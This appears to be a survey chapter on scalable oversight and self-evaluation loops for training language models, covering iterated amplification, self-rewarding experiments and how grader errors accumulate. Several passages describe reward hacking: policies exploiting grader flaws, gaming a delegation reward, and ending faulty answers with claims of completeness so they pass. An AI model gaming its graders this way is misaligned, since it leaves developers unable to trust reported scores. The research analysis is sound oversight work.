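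The distinction affects reward hacking, because choosing the best of many answers also finds answers that the grader wrongly scores highly. Dai asked whether long training would eventually sample an answer that exploits a flaw in the amplified grader, and then make that answer more common. William_S agreed that this could happen in both versions. He hoped the grader could use more computation as the number of samples grew, or reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one, but said both ideas still needed to be worked out.

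X usually learns faster by imitation when the human examples are good, because it doesn't have to discover good answers for itself. Reinforcement may do better when the examples are mediocre or hard to copy exactly. Imitation also works poorly if the amplified system is much more capable than X can become. For example, a review that copies 95% of an expert's words but gets the conclusion wrong is a close imitation, even though it's a bad review. Reinforcement avoids this problem by grading X's own attempt.

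Developers can use both methods in the same tree. X could learn by imitation to judge whether a source supports a sentence, and by reinforcement to find the most relevant passage. The reward would depend on how useful the passage is to that judgement. X would then become a better grader as it got better at finding passages.

### When grades are inconsistent or uneven

An amplified grader may still give inconsistent scores. Suppose two reviews deserve scores of 70 and 72, and each grade has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5. The worse review will get the higher grade about 39% of the time. Comparing the reviews side by side may help, because some of the errors affect both equally and cancel. If comparison reduces the standard deviation of the error in the difference from about 7 to 2, the grader will prefer the worse review only 16% of the time.

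To train on comparisons, the developer can have two copies of the policy write answers a and b, and reward them with C(a, b) and C(b, a). The comparison should satisfy

C(a, b) = −C(b, a)

so that one answer gains what the other loses. The developer can enforce the equation by asking in both orders and taking half the difference. The grader doesn't need a consistent score for every possible answer. If training fully succeeds, the policy won't give an answer that is clearly worse than another it could have produced.

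Rewards can also differ greatly in size. Suppose that one cooking question in 100 is about canning food at altitude, where bad advice can cause botulism, and a mistake there costs 100 times as much as any other. About 60% of training batches of 50 questions would contain no canning question at all, and the rest would contain very large rewards. The developer can make canning questions half of the training set and multiply each reward by the question's true share divided by its share in training:

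- canning: 100 × 0.01/0.5 = 2
- everything else: 1 × 0.99/0.5 = 1.98

The rewards are now about the same size, and the average balance between the two kinds of question hasn't changed. GRPO would cancel these multipliers when it divides by the standard deviation, so the balance would then depend on how often each kind of question appears. Either way, the developer needs to know in advance which questions are dangerous.

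### Recursive reward modelling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a closely related scheme that starts from human feedback. A user first trains a model, A₁, on tasks they can judge. A₁ then helps the user judge the work of A₂, which helps with A₃, and so on. To train a model that writes fantasy novels, for example, the user could have assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel. Leike and colleagues described the method as iterated amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation.

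The scheme assumes that judging work is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues noted that this fails for yes-or-no questions, since checking a bare "yes" takes as much work as answering the question. That is a problem for evaluation trees, because the verdicts that become rewards are often just yes or no. They propose asking for an explanation as well. In the literature review, the model would have to cite the passage that supports each sentence, which is much easier to check than an unsupported verdict.

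The split also has to cover everything that matters. Nothing in the literature-review tree concerns readability, so a policy could earn full marks with 120 accurate sentences in a confusing order. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose how to split the evaluation and another point out what is missing. They considered it an open question whether small mistakes by one assistant lead to larger ones in the next model.

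### Summarising whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tested a similar method with people in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A program cut each book into passages, and a GPT-3 model summarised each passage. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the book. People trained the model at several levels by writing example summaries and by choosing between pairs of its own. Each summary was a separate training task, and no reward passed between levels.

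Labellers judged a summary only against the text the model had been given, so they didn't need to read the book. Collecting the data without splitting the task would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

For the final test, labellers read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than human ones, and many read like lists of events. Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single step, because the final summary contained mistakes from every level.

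One of those mistakes came from *Pride and Prejudice*. A character is asked for her hand in a dance, but the model, which had only a short passage, summarised this as a marriage proposal. A labeller at the next level, comparing a new summary with the earlier ones, would have no reason to object if it repeated the mistake.

The study also gives some evidence on how reinforcement learning compares with imitation. For summaries of single passages, a smaller model trained on 10,000 human examples and 10,000 comparisons did significantly better than one trained by imitation on 20,000 examples. With half as much data, the two methods did about equally well. Comparisons were also three times as fast to collect as examples.

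Wu, Ouyang and colleagues split books in a fixed way and trained the model on people's overall preferences. Their experiment supports the idea that models can help people evaluate long work, but it didn't test training on a model's own grades or with several rewards.

### One model that splits, solves and grades

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, come closer to combining amplification with self-evaluation. In their method, SERA, a model can split a task and pass the parts to copies of itself, which can split them again. Before a copy starts, the model that delegated the work writes a rubric with weighted criteria. Another call to the same model then grades the result:

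s = g × Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ

Here g is 1 if the copy completed its task and 0 if it didn't, wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is its score from 0 to 1.

SERA has three rewards, but each training step uses only one, so the developer doesn't have to add them together. The score s trains the model to solve subtasks, and a second reward trains it to split tasks well. If the whole task succeeds, each delegation earns a reward equal to the share of the tree's end points below it, so a delegation with four of the ten end points below it earns 0.4. A model could therefore earn full credit by passing its entire task to one copy of itself, which seems like an easy way to cheat.

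The third reward trains the model to write rubrics. The model attempts the same subtask several times, and a program or an outside judge decides which attempts succeeded. The rubric loses reward unless it scores each success above each failure by a margin δ:

loss = max(0, δ − s_success + s_failure)

If δ is 0.2 and the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, the loss is 0.1. Lyu and colleagues use outside verdicts here because a model given task rewards for its rubrics could learn to write rubrics that its own work easily passes.

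Lyu and colleagues report average gains of 5.4 and 13.1 percentage points over strong recursive agents on two benchmarks. Rubrics from a model without rubric training helped little and inconsistently, but after training, the model's own scores worked better as rewards than the outside judge's verdicts. A program could still check whether the whole task succeeded, so SERA doesn't show that the method works where nobody can verify the outcome.

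### How amplification differs from simple self-grading

| Method | Who splits the work | What helps the grader | Who or what has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-grading with one prompt | Nobody | Only that judging may be easier than writing | The model |
| 2018 amplification experiments | A program in place of a person | Answers from copies of the model | The same program |
| Recursive reward modelling | The user | Earlier models | The user |
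| Book summaries | A program | Summaries of each part | Human labellers |
| SERA | The model | Rubric training on outside verdicts | A check of the outcome |

Splitting an evaluation is useful only if it produces better verdicts. Suppose a model correctly judges whether a source supports a sentence 80% of the time. If splitting the judgment into three subquestions raises this to 88%, the model can learn from the combined verdicts, but if accuracy stays at 80%, it has little to learn from them, however detailed the grades are. Christiano and colleagues point out that the improvement can be small and inefficient, as long as several copies working together do better than one. A developer can test whether splitting improves accuracy on human-labelled sentences before any training.

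The person at the top of the tree decides what the grades should reward, including whether a review of cooking research should mention pasta. In practice H′ makes most of these decisions, because asking the person every time would take too much of their time. H′ first learns how the person responds to X's early, clumsy answers. The person may respond differently to later answers that are polished but wrong, so the algorithm keeps consulting them and updating H′ throughout training.

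## What repeated rounds of self-evaluation have achieved

In most published loops, the policy improves for two to four rounds, while the grader improves little after its first training. That first training nearly always uses labels from people or a stronger model. A model rewarded only for agreeing with itself often improves and then collapses. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest results, from a model for mathematical proofs, but gives no scores by round.

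### Better answers from a similar judge

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* started with Llama 2 70B and two sets of seed data. One had 3,200 prompts with good human-written answers. The other had 1,630 examples of grading, based on answers that people had ranked without giving scores or reasons. A model wrote the scores and reasons, and the researchers kept those that matched the human rankings. Training on both sets produced the first model, M₁.

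M₁ wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times from 0 to 5. The grading prompt covered relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but each grading produced only one overall score. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and trained M₂ on 3,964 such pairs with direct preference optimization. M₂ then graded its own answers the same way, producing 6,942 pairs to train M₃. The paper counts three iterations, but only two used self-grading.

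| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length | School-level maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without grading examples | not reported | 65.1% | not reported | 50.7% |
| M₁ | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 | 60.3% |
| M₂ | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 | 59.3% |
| M₃ | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 | 57.7% |

The seed examples raised the grader's agreement with people by 13.6 points, and the two self-graded rounds added another 3.0. Neither round included new grading examples, so the researchers attribute the later gain to the model getting better at following instructions in general.

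The win rates are harder to interpret because GPT-4 judged the answers, which more than doubled in length, and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers. The later models also did better when the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, but people can favour longer answers too. On tests with fixed answers, M₃ did worse than M₁ at school-level maths, science questions, factual recall and completing everyday scenarios.

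The loop also used an outside model. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the trained model's new answers with its previous ones, and the researchers used the results to decide when to stop.

Other researchers have found that these gains can reverse. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ran a similar judge-based loop on a version of Llama-3-8B. The model's win rate rose from 20.3% to 21.8%, then fell to 16.9%. The paper's own method, which calculates rewards from the model's probabilities, also got worse in the third round. The researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed.

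### Training the judge on its own verdicts

The self-rewarding loop does not train the model to judge, a weakness that *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) addressed. The researchers first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the earlier paper's grading examples. In each of four rounds, the model then wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer 11 times.

The researchers also used the 11 grades to train the model as a judge. For each prompt, they took the answer whose scores varied most. The model, which had written and graded the answers, then compared its judgements of that answer in pairs, and the best and worst judgements became a training pair. To keep answers from getting longer, the researchers chose the shortest answer among those with scores near the top.

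The table compares this loop with one that trained only the answers. Win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo and adjusted for length.

| Round | Wins, judging also trained | Wins, only answers trained | Agreement with people, judging also trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 27.9% | 26.9% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 32.7% | 30.4% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 35.5% | 34.9% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 39.4% | 35.5% | 63.0% |

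The policy improved in every round, but the judge was about as good at the end as at the start. The judge scored highest in round 2, though this peak may be partly noise, since the test had only 190 prompts.

The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, because the model had become poor at evaluating its own judgements. In round 1, it preferred the judgement with the higher score 63.0% of the time. By round 2, it did so 97.7% of the time. When two judgements gave the same score, how often it chose the one it saw first rose from 47.8% to 87.8%. Training on these comparisons also raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish a good answer from a better one.

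It is also unclear how much the judge training helped the policy. The largest advantage over the simpler loop, 3.9 points, appeared in round 4, two rounds after the judge training had stopped. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the simpler loop was slightly ahead after round 3. The final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

### Grading one step at a time

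Self-rewarding had done little for mathematics, possibly in part because a single score is a poor way to judge a long solution. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tested two ways for GPT-4o to grade mathematical reasoning. Its agreement with people was 0.32 when it scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it chose between two possible next steps. Some of this gap arises because chance agreement is higher when there are only two options.

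The researchers therefore built a loop around comparisons of single steps. To get examples of good judging, they first used a reward model trained on human step labels to find pairs of better and worse steps, then had OpenAI's o1 write the judgements. They kept a pair only if o1's judgement matched the reward model's whichever step was shown first. They used 4,167 of these examples, along with 28,889 worked solutions, to train M₁ from Qwen2.5-Math.

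At each point in a new problem, the model wrote six candidate next steps and compared each with the other five. It continued from the candidate with the most wins. The candidates with the most and fewest wins became a training pair, so the model learned which step to prefer given the same problem and earlier steps. Three self-graded rounds used 400, 800 and 1,200 problems.

The first four rows show average accuracy on six sets of maths problems, and the last two show how often the model chose the better step.

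| Measure | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ | M₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, steps graded | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| 7B model, whole answers graded | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| 72B model, steps graded | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |
| 72B model, whole answers graded | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% |
| 7B model, judging steps | 92.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| 72B model, judging steps | 95.6% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.6% |

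Step grading did better with both models, but the average overstates the 72B model's improvement. About 80% of its gain came from two small competition sets, where it solved eight more problems in total. The 7B model's rise from 69.5% to 73.3% on MATH is more convincing. The two kinds of loop also started from different grading examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finer feedback.

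The judge did not improve after M₁. Before training on the outside data, the 7B model chose the better step 57.2% of the time and the 72B model 73.4%, so the improvement in judging came with that data, not from the self-graded rounds. Zhang and colleagues see a small recovery in the later rounds as a sign that getting better at mathematics improves judging, but changes this small on 500 test pairs could easily be due to chance.

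The feedback also became coarser as training went on. On MATH, the 72B model's solutions fell from an average of 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step grew from 61 to 97 units of length. Solutions stayed about as long overall, so each verdict covered more text. A developer who lets the policy decide where a step ends can't assume that the feedback will stay as dense.

### From easy cases to hard ones

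A grader can also train on its own labels without involving a policy. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on 15% of a dataset of human preferences and had it label the rest. They then retrained it on the labels it was most confident about and repeated the process.

The first loops used easy pairs, in which the reward model gave one answer more than a 55% chance of being good and the other less than 45%. When easy pairs stopped helping, the researchers added harder ones, such as two good answers whose probabilities still differed substantially. The first loop raised accuracy by 4.5 points on average, the second helped least, and the harder pairs in the third brought further gains.

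Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, final accuracy averaged 7.9 points higher than after training on the initial human labels alone. This was within 0.3 points of reward models trained on the full set of human labels. Self-labelling can work because a model's confident labels are usually more accurate than its other labels. But it can't correct a mistake that the model makes confidently every time, and labels from one loop, including any wrong ones, stayed in the training data for the next.

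This was an easier test than a full self-evaluation loop because the answers never changed. Huang and colleagues trained a policy only after the reward model was finished, so no policy could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes while that model was still being trained. They suggest adding the policy to each loop but didn't try it because of the computing power it would require.

A related line of research tests whether graders trained on reliable labels for easy problems can judge hard ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues trained graders on the easier levels of the MATH problems, and the graders helped select better solutions to problems at the hardest levels. This is encouraging for oversight, since people could label the work they understand and leave the rest to the grader. But the researchers knew the answers to the hard problems, so they could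 confirm that the grader worked. For problems that nobody can solve, a developer would have to assume that the grader still works.

### A second grader for reported faults

A mathematical proof often has no final number to check, so Shao and colleagues trained a grader to read it. The grader lists any faults it finds, then gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal error. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs to provide the first training data. For each proof, the grader earned

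1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is its score and s is the mathematician's.

Under this reward, a grader that correctly gives a proof 0 earns full marks even if the fault it reports doesn't exist. The researchers therefore had mathematicians rate the grader's reports and trained a second grader on those ratings. The second grader checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score, and its rating multiplies the first grader's reward.

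The average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The second grader supplied both the training signal and the final ratings, so some of the rise could come from features that this grader happens to rate highly, rather than from better reports. Ratings from mathematicians who had not seen the training would be better evidence.

### Paying the policy to admit mistakes

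The researchers then used the grader to train a policy to write proofs. When they asked the policy to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader could easily find faults. They responded by rewarding the policy for both the proof and the self-assessment. Leaving out a check on the format, the reward is

R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)q

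Here s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the policy's own score, and q is the second grader's rating of the self-assessment. If q is 1, the rewards are as follows.

| Grader's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A policy that can't solve a problem gets a higher reward by admitting it. A policy that can solve it gains nothing by deliberately writing a bad proof and describing its faults accurately, because the two rewards are weighted so that a correct proof gets at least 0.76 whatever the policy says about it.

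However, the formula defines honesty as agreement with the grader. The policy earns the full reward of 1 if it and the grader both miss a fatal error, but earns less if it reports an error that the grader missed.

### Replacing the mathematicians

Better proofs contain subtler errors, so labelling new proofs took the mathematicians longer as the policy improved. The researchers first helped them by showing them several of the grader's reports for each proof. They then automated the whole process:

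1. The grader writes several independent reports on each new proof.
2. The second grader checks every report of a fault several times, and the report stands if most of the checks support it.
3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault stands, the proof gets 1. The researchers discard the remaining cases or send them to mathematicians.

Suppose one report has a 20% chance of finding a subtle error. If the reports are independent, 16 of them have a 97% chance of finding it. But if each report also has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting a fault in a correct proof, 16 reports have an 81% chance of at least one false alarm. The second grader is needed to remove these false alarms. The process relies on faults being easier to confirm than to find, and it can't help with an error that the grader never notices.

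In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say checks found good agreement with experts, but give no figures. They also don't say how many rounds they ran or how the grader and policy scored after each, so readers can't tell how much the automatic rounds added.

In tests graded by people, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. For these results, the model started with 64 proofs of each problem and wrote 64 reports on each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and when the model failed, it usually identified real faults in its own work. This suggests the grader stayed close to expert standards, at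 least in competition mathematics.

The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, but this is weaker evidence because the final grader from the same training loop did the scoring.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Some researchers remove the judge. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a method that samples several answers to a problem and rewards those that match the most common one. The model can learn from this as long as the most common answer is right more often than a single answer is.

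Suppose a model tries 100 problems. On 70 of them, it gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 30, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer more often. Its overall accuracy is 48%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70%, but it can no longer solve any of the other 30 problems. Before training, eight attempts at one of those problems had an 83% chance of including the right answer.

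*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on majority votes drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

Performance may fall instead of levelling off. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested two rewards, majority voting and self-certainty, which measures the model's confidence in its own words. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed stable on mathematics with majority voting, but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. Every other model failed in some way during long training. For example, when the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on science questions, the majority-vote reward rose sharply and performance then declined, while self-certainty caused a complete collapse.

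One likely reason for the decline is that a model can easily find ways to agree with itself. *Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes the decline to trivial solutions that earn a high reward. An extreme case would be giving the same answer to every problem. The paper's method makes the reward depend less on the current policy. According to Yang and colleagues' survey, it compares answers to related versions of a question and uses a teacher model that changes slowly. This reduces collapse, but the teacher still comes from the same model.

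Encouraging the policy to try other answers helps only up to a point. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that exploration that treats all answers alike can't change how they rank by probability. Such exploration can keep the right answer among the samples, but can't make it more common than a wrong majority answer. A fixed bonus for rare answers prevented collapse when the researchers added it before GRPO divided the rewards by their standard deviation, but not when they added it afterwards.

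Some mathematical results support self-rewarding, but they may not apply to a model that follows a rubric. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer, which is much closer to a measure of confidence than to a check of whether the answer is accurate or complete. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled when training without labels works.

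### What kept the loops on course

| Loop | What received a grade | What trained the grader | Self-graded rounds | Outside reference after the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | Whole answer | Human rankings, then only the policy's training | 2 | Claude 2, to choose when to stop |
| Meta-Rewarding | Whole answer | Human rankings, then its own verdicts for two rounds | 4 | None reported |
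| Self-Evolved Reward Learning | Whole answer | Human labels, then its own confident labels | 3, without a policy | None reported |
| Process-based Self-Rewarding | Single step | Labels from o1 and a reward model, then only the policy's training | 3 | None reported |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Whole proof, with faults listed | Mathematicians, then automatic labels | Not stated | Mathematicians, until the last two rounds |
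| Majority voting | Final answer | No separate grader | Continuous | None |

Meta-Rewarding and Process-based Self-Rewarding both improved the policy without an outside reference, but they ran for only three or four rounds, while the self-agreement runs failed during prolonged training. Nobody knows whether the two judge-based loops avoided failure because their method was better or because they stopped early. The fall in the third round of the Llama-3 experiment is a reason for caution.

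A trained judge has one clear advantage over a majority vote, which always treats the most common answer as correct. If every answer to a question contains the same mistake, the judge may still give them all low scores. That advantage depends on what the judge learned from its seed data, and none of these loops shows a large, lasting improvement in judging once a policy was involved. DeepSeekMath-V2 may be an exception, but only measurements from each round could confirm it.

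Developers can check a model's self-evaluation against an outside standard without asking people to label everything. Moonshot AI did this for its Kimi K2 model in 2025. A critic based on the model compared open-ended answers using written rubrics, and Moonshot also kept training the critic on tasks whose answers a program could check. This should correct some mistaken judgements, although skill at recognising correct code may not carry over to judging whether an explanation is helpful.

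Another option is to stop changing the grader. In *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (2026), a new model proposes questions about images in each round, but the original model still filters them. *Reward Engine* (2026) tests an evaluator on counterexamples before use, accepts a repair only if the evaluator still passes earlier tests, and then freezes it. A frozen grader can't drift, but the policy has more time to find the grader's remaining mistakes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that self-improvement loops do not become stable on their own, even when answers are easy to verify.

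### Which loops amplify the grader

Iterated amplification needs a grader that does better with help than alone, and then a new grader that learns from the result. Most of these loops lack one or both parts. The self-rewarding experiments average three or 11 grades, which reduces random error but does not remove errors that all the grades share. Process-based Self-Rewarding divides the solution into steps, but the model judges each comparison directly, and none of those judgements trains it to judge better. Meta-Rewarding does train the judge, using the model's evaluations of its own verdicts, but those evaluations became so biased that the researchers stopped using them.

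DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closest to iterated amplification. Its labelling process uses one grader to find faults in a proof and another to confirm them, combines many calls to both, and trains the next grader on the resulting labels. This is amplification followed by distillation, but the only division of the task is the fixed one between finding faults and confirming them. Every report still covers the whole proof, and no model breaks the question "Is this proof correct?" into questions about separate lemmas or cases.

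The experiment also doesn't test several rewards over repeated rounds. The policy's two rewards concern the quality of the proof and the accuracy of its self-assessment, not separate qualities of the proof such as rigour and clarity. To test whether the grader was being amplified, mathematicians could label a set of new proofs after each round. The developers could then use those labels to compare the accuracy of a single report from the current grader, the combined automatic labels, and a single report from the next grader. Amplification would make the combined labels more accurate than the current grader's single report, and successful distillation would preserve most of that gain in the next grader.

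## How errors in several rewards carry over from one round to the next

When each trained model helps to grade the next, one grader's mistake can become part of the standard the next one learns. With several rewards, this can happen on one criterion while the other graders stay accurate and the combined score keeps rising. Studies of self-grading loops have so far not reported results for each criterion in each round, so there is no direct evidence of this. Calculations and related experiments suggest that the danger depends mostly on whether successive graders make the same kind of mistake and whether anyone outside the loop corrects them.

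### How fast small changes add up

Suppose each new grader reverses 2% of its predecessor's yes-or-no verdicts at random. After n rounds, the chance that a verdict still matches the first grader's is

½[1 + (1 − 2 × 0.02)ⁿ]

This is slightly higher than 0.98ⁿ because a second reversal restores the original verdict. If reversals on different criteria are independent, raising the result to the fifth power gives the chance that all five criteria match.

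| Rounds | One criterion matches | All five match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% |
| 5 | 91% | 62% |
| 10 | 83% | 40% |
| 20 | 72% | 19% |

These figures measure drift. A changed verdict may be an improvement, so they are error rates only if the first grader was right.

If the grader makes its errors on the same answers for every criterion, the share of answers with no wrong grade rises from 62% towards 91%, but the remaining answers are graded wrongly on every criterion.

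Errors in a consistent direction are more worrying than random ones. Suppose half of all answers deserve a "no", and each new grader turns 4% of its predecessor's "no" verdicts into "yes" but never the reverse. This again changes 2% of all verdicts in the first round, and agreement after five rounds is again 91%. But 18% of faulty answers pass, compared with 9% under random reversals. A developer who tracks only agreement can't distinguish the two cases.

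Corrections from outside the loop limit how far errors accumulate. If human labels fix half of the wrong verdicts after every round, the error rate settles just below 2% instead of climbing towards 50%, and all five criteria match about 91% of the time. If the labels fix only a tenth, the error rate eventually reaches 13%, and all five match 49% of the time. Any mistake that the human labels share with the grader goes uncorrected and accumulates as before.

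### Four ways the rewards can fail

Answers can get worse on a criterion with a weak grader while the average score rises. Suppose three criteria have equal weights, and the graders for accuracy and completeness make no mistakes. In one round, the share of answers that meet each of these two criteria rises from 70% to 80%. The share of relevant answers falls from 70% to 60%, but the relevance grader now wrongly credits 30% of irrelevant answers, up from 10%. The reported relevance score therefore falls only from 73% to 72%, and the average of the three scores rises from 71% to 77%. If the developer trains the next grader on these verdicts, it also learns to credit more irrelevant answers.

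Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, saw a similar divergence with a single overall score. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, using the same model as the grader and a much stronger model in place of a human expert. In later rounds, the grader's scores were close to the maximum even after they had updated its grading prompt, while the expert's scores levelled off or fell.

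Weights that suit one model can also suit its successor badly. Wu and colleagues' weights were 0.5 for accuracy and 0.3 for relevance, and 74.9% of their starting model's sentences passed the accuracy check. If irrelevant sentences are as accurate as the rest, an irrelevant sentence without commas or semicolons earned, on average,

−0.3 + 0.5 × (0.749 − 0.251) ≈ −0.05

For a model whose sentences pass 95% of the time, the same sentence receives a reward of −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = +0.15. The same weights that discourage padding at first begin to reward it once more than 80% of sentences pass. Wu and colleagues' trained policy reached 82.5% in a single round.

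Adjusting the grader for the new model may not restore the agreement between the grader's scores and an expert's. After 350 training steps, Ye and Benton collected new expert feedback and used it to write new grading prompts, but the correlation between the two sets of scores generally stayed below its level at the start of training.

Training can sacrifice qualities that none of the rewards measure. A common safeguard is to penalize the model for drifting from its starting point, but repeated rounds weaken this penalty. If each round starts from the latest model, the penalty counts only the drift within that round. Five rounds of small changes in the same direction can then move the model as far as a single large change that the penalty would have prevented. A developer can instead penalize drift from the original model in every round, but this also slows the changes the developer wants.

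Finally, a developer may build the next grader from a policy that was trained to score well with the current one. Suppose the current grader passes any faulty answer that ends by claiming to be complete, and fails all other faulty answers. If training raises the share of faulty answers that end this way from 10% to 60%, the share that pass also rises from 10% to 60%, although the grader's rule hasn't changed. The next grader learns from those verdicts. If it is built from the trained policy, its initial weights also make the claim highly probable, and Awuni and colleagues found that model judges favour text to which they assign a high probability. Their study involved no training, so it only suggests that a habit could pass from policy to grader in this way.

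### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

An old question about iterated amplification is whether small errors stay small. In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of AI, set out his objections to the scheme, and Christiano replied to each.

Yudkowsky argued that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. Good people could each carry out one step of a computer program by hand without knowing what the program does, and their goodness would have no effect on the result. Christiano agreed, but said his case didn't rest on the parts being good. In his view, systems come to pursue the wrong goals because some optimisation process pushes them that way. He aimed to start with weak models free of harmful optimisation, combine them without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat.

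Training on several rewards makes this reply harder to use, because reinforcement learning is itself an optimisation process that pushes the policy towards whatever the graders overrate. Yudkowsky's point about parts also applies to criteria. An answer can be bad as a whole even if every grader is right about its own criterion, as when medical answers met more of a detailed rubric but became much less appropriate. Separate criteria do have one advantage over his example, because a person can often check a single verdict and understand what it means, which isn't true of a single step in a huge program.

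Yudkowsky also doubted that small deviations would stay small, because distillation copies the amplified system imperfectly and every round adds new errors. He thought the kind of error mattered a great deal. A copy of a trustworthy person that was only slightly less intelligent would probably be safe, but a copy that passed for that person in conversation could differ in any way people can't detect.

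Christiano expected the copies to be imperfect, but he hoped they would be incompetent rather than harmful. He also hoped that a stronger overseer with insight into a weaker model's reasoning could catch harmful side effects. He considered both this kind of oversight and making models reliable in the worst case hard problems, and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

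Yudkowsky had in mind side effects that a test of the intended behaviour can't reveal. For example, a program might solve a Rubik's Cube and also use the computer's memory to send phone signals, which checking the cube wouldn't detect. More criteria would cover more side effects, but only those that somebody has thought of.

Another of his examples was AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. It could learn from its own search because the rules of Go determine who has won. If a network's moves are judged only by its own evaluations, nothing shows whether more training has made it better or worse. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an unlimited time, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually. With several rewards, some criteria have an outside check, as Go does, and others don't. A program can check in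 every round whether a cited paper exists, but no such check settles whether a sentence is relevant, so relevance is more likely to drift.

Yudkowsky's remaining objection was that some thinking may not divide into small pieces. He imagined workers who start out knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and must then hand over to someone new. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. He could see them doing this only by following steps they didn't understand, in which case their good intentions wouldn't guide the result. Christiano saw this as a disagreement about how far thinking can be divided, and proposed settling it with experiments on simpler tasks.

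Grading by criterion needs only the weaker assumption that a grader can judge some qualities of an answer separately. The objection still matters for each criterion. Splitting helps check whether sources support a review's claims, but it may not help judge whether the review's main idea is good. The grader for that quality would then stay as weak as before while the policy and the other graders improved.

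The drift arithmetic gives both Yudkowsky and Christiano some support. A change of 2% per round eventually leaves little of the original standard, as Yudkowsky feared, unless good outside corrections keep the error small, which they can do however many rounds the developer runs. In a later exchange, Christiano put the chance that alignment methods would scale well with more capable AI at more than one in three, and believed Yudkowsky put it below one in ten.

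### Reliability amplification

Christiano had already proposed a partial answer to accumulating errors in 2016. Combining many decisions makes a system more capable but less reliable if any one failure spoils the result. *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter on the scheme, gives the example of ten decisions that each go wrong 1% of the time. The chance that at least one goes wrong is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

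Reliability amplification is meant to reduce the failure rate of each part before the parts are combined. In Christiano's version, three copies of a model discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and all three vote on which proposals to approve. If each copy fails 1% of the time and failures are independent, at least two of the three fail together about 0.03% of the time. At least one of ten such decisions would then fail about 0.3% of the time, compared with 9.6% if a single copy made each decision.

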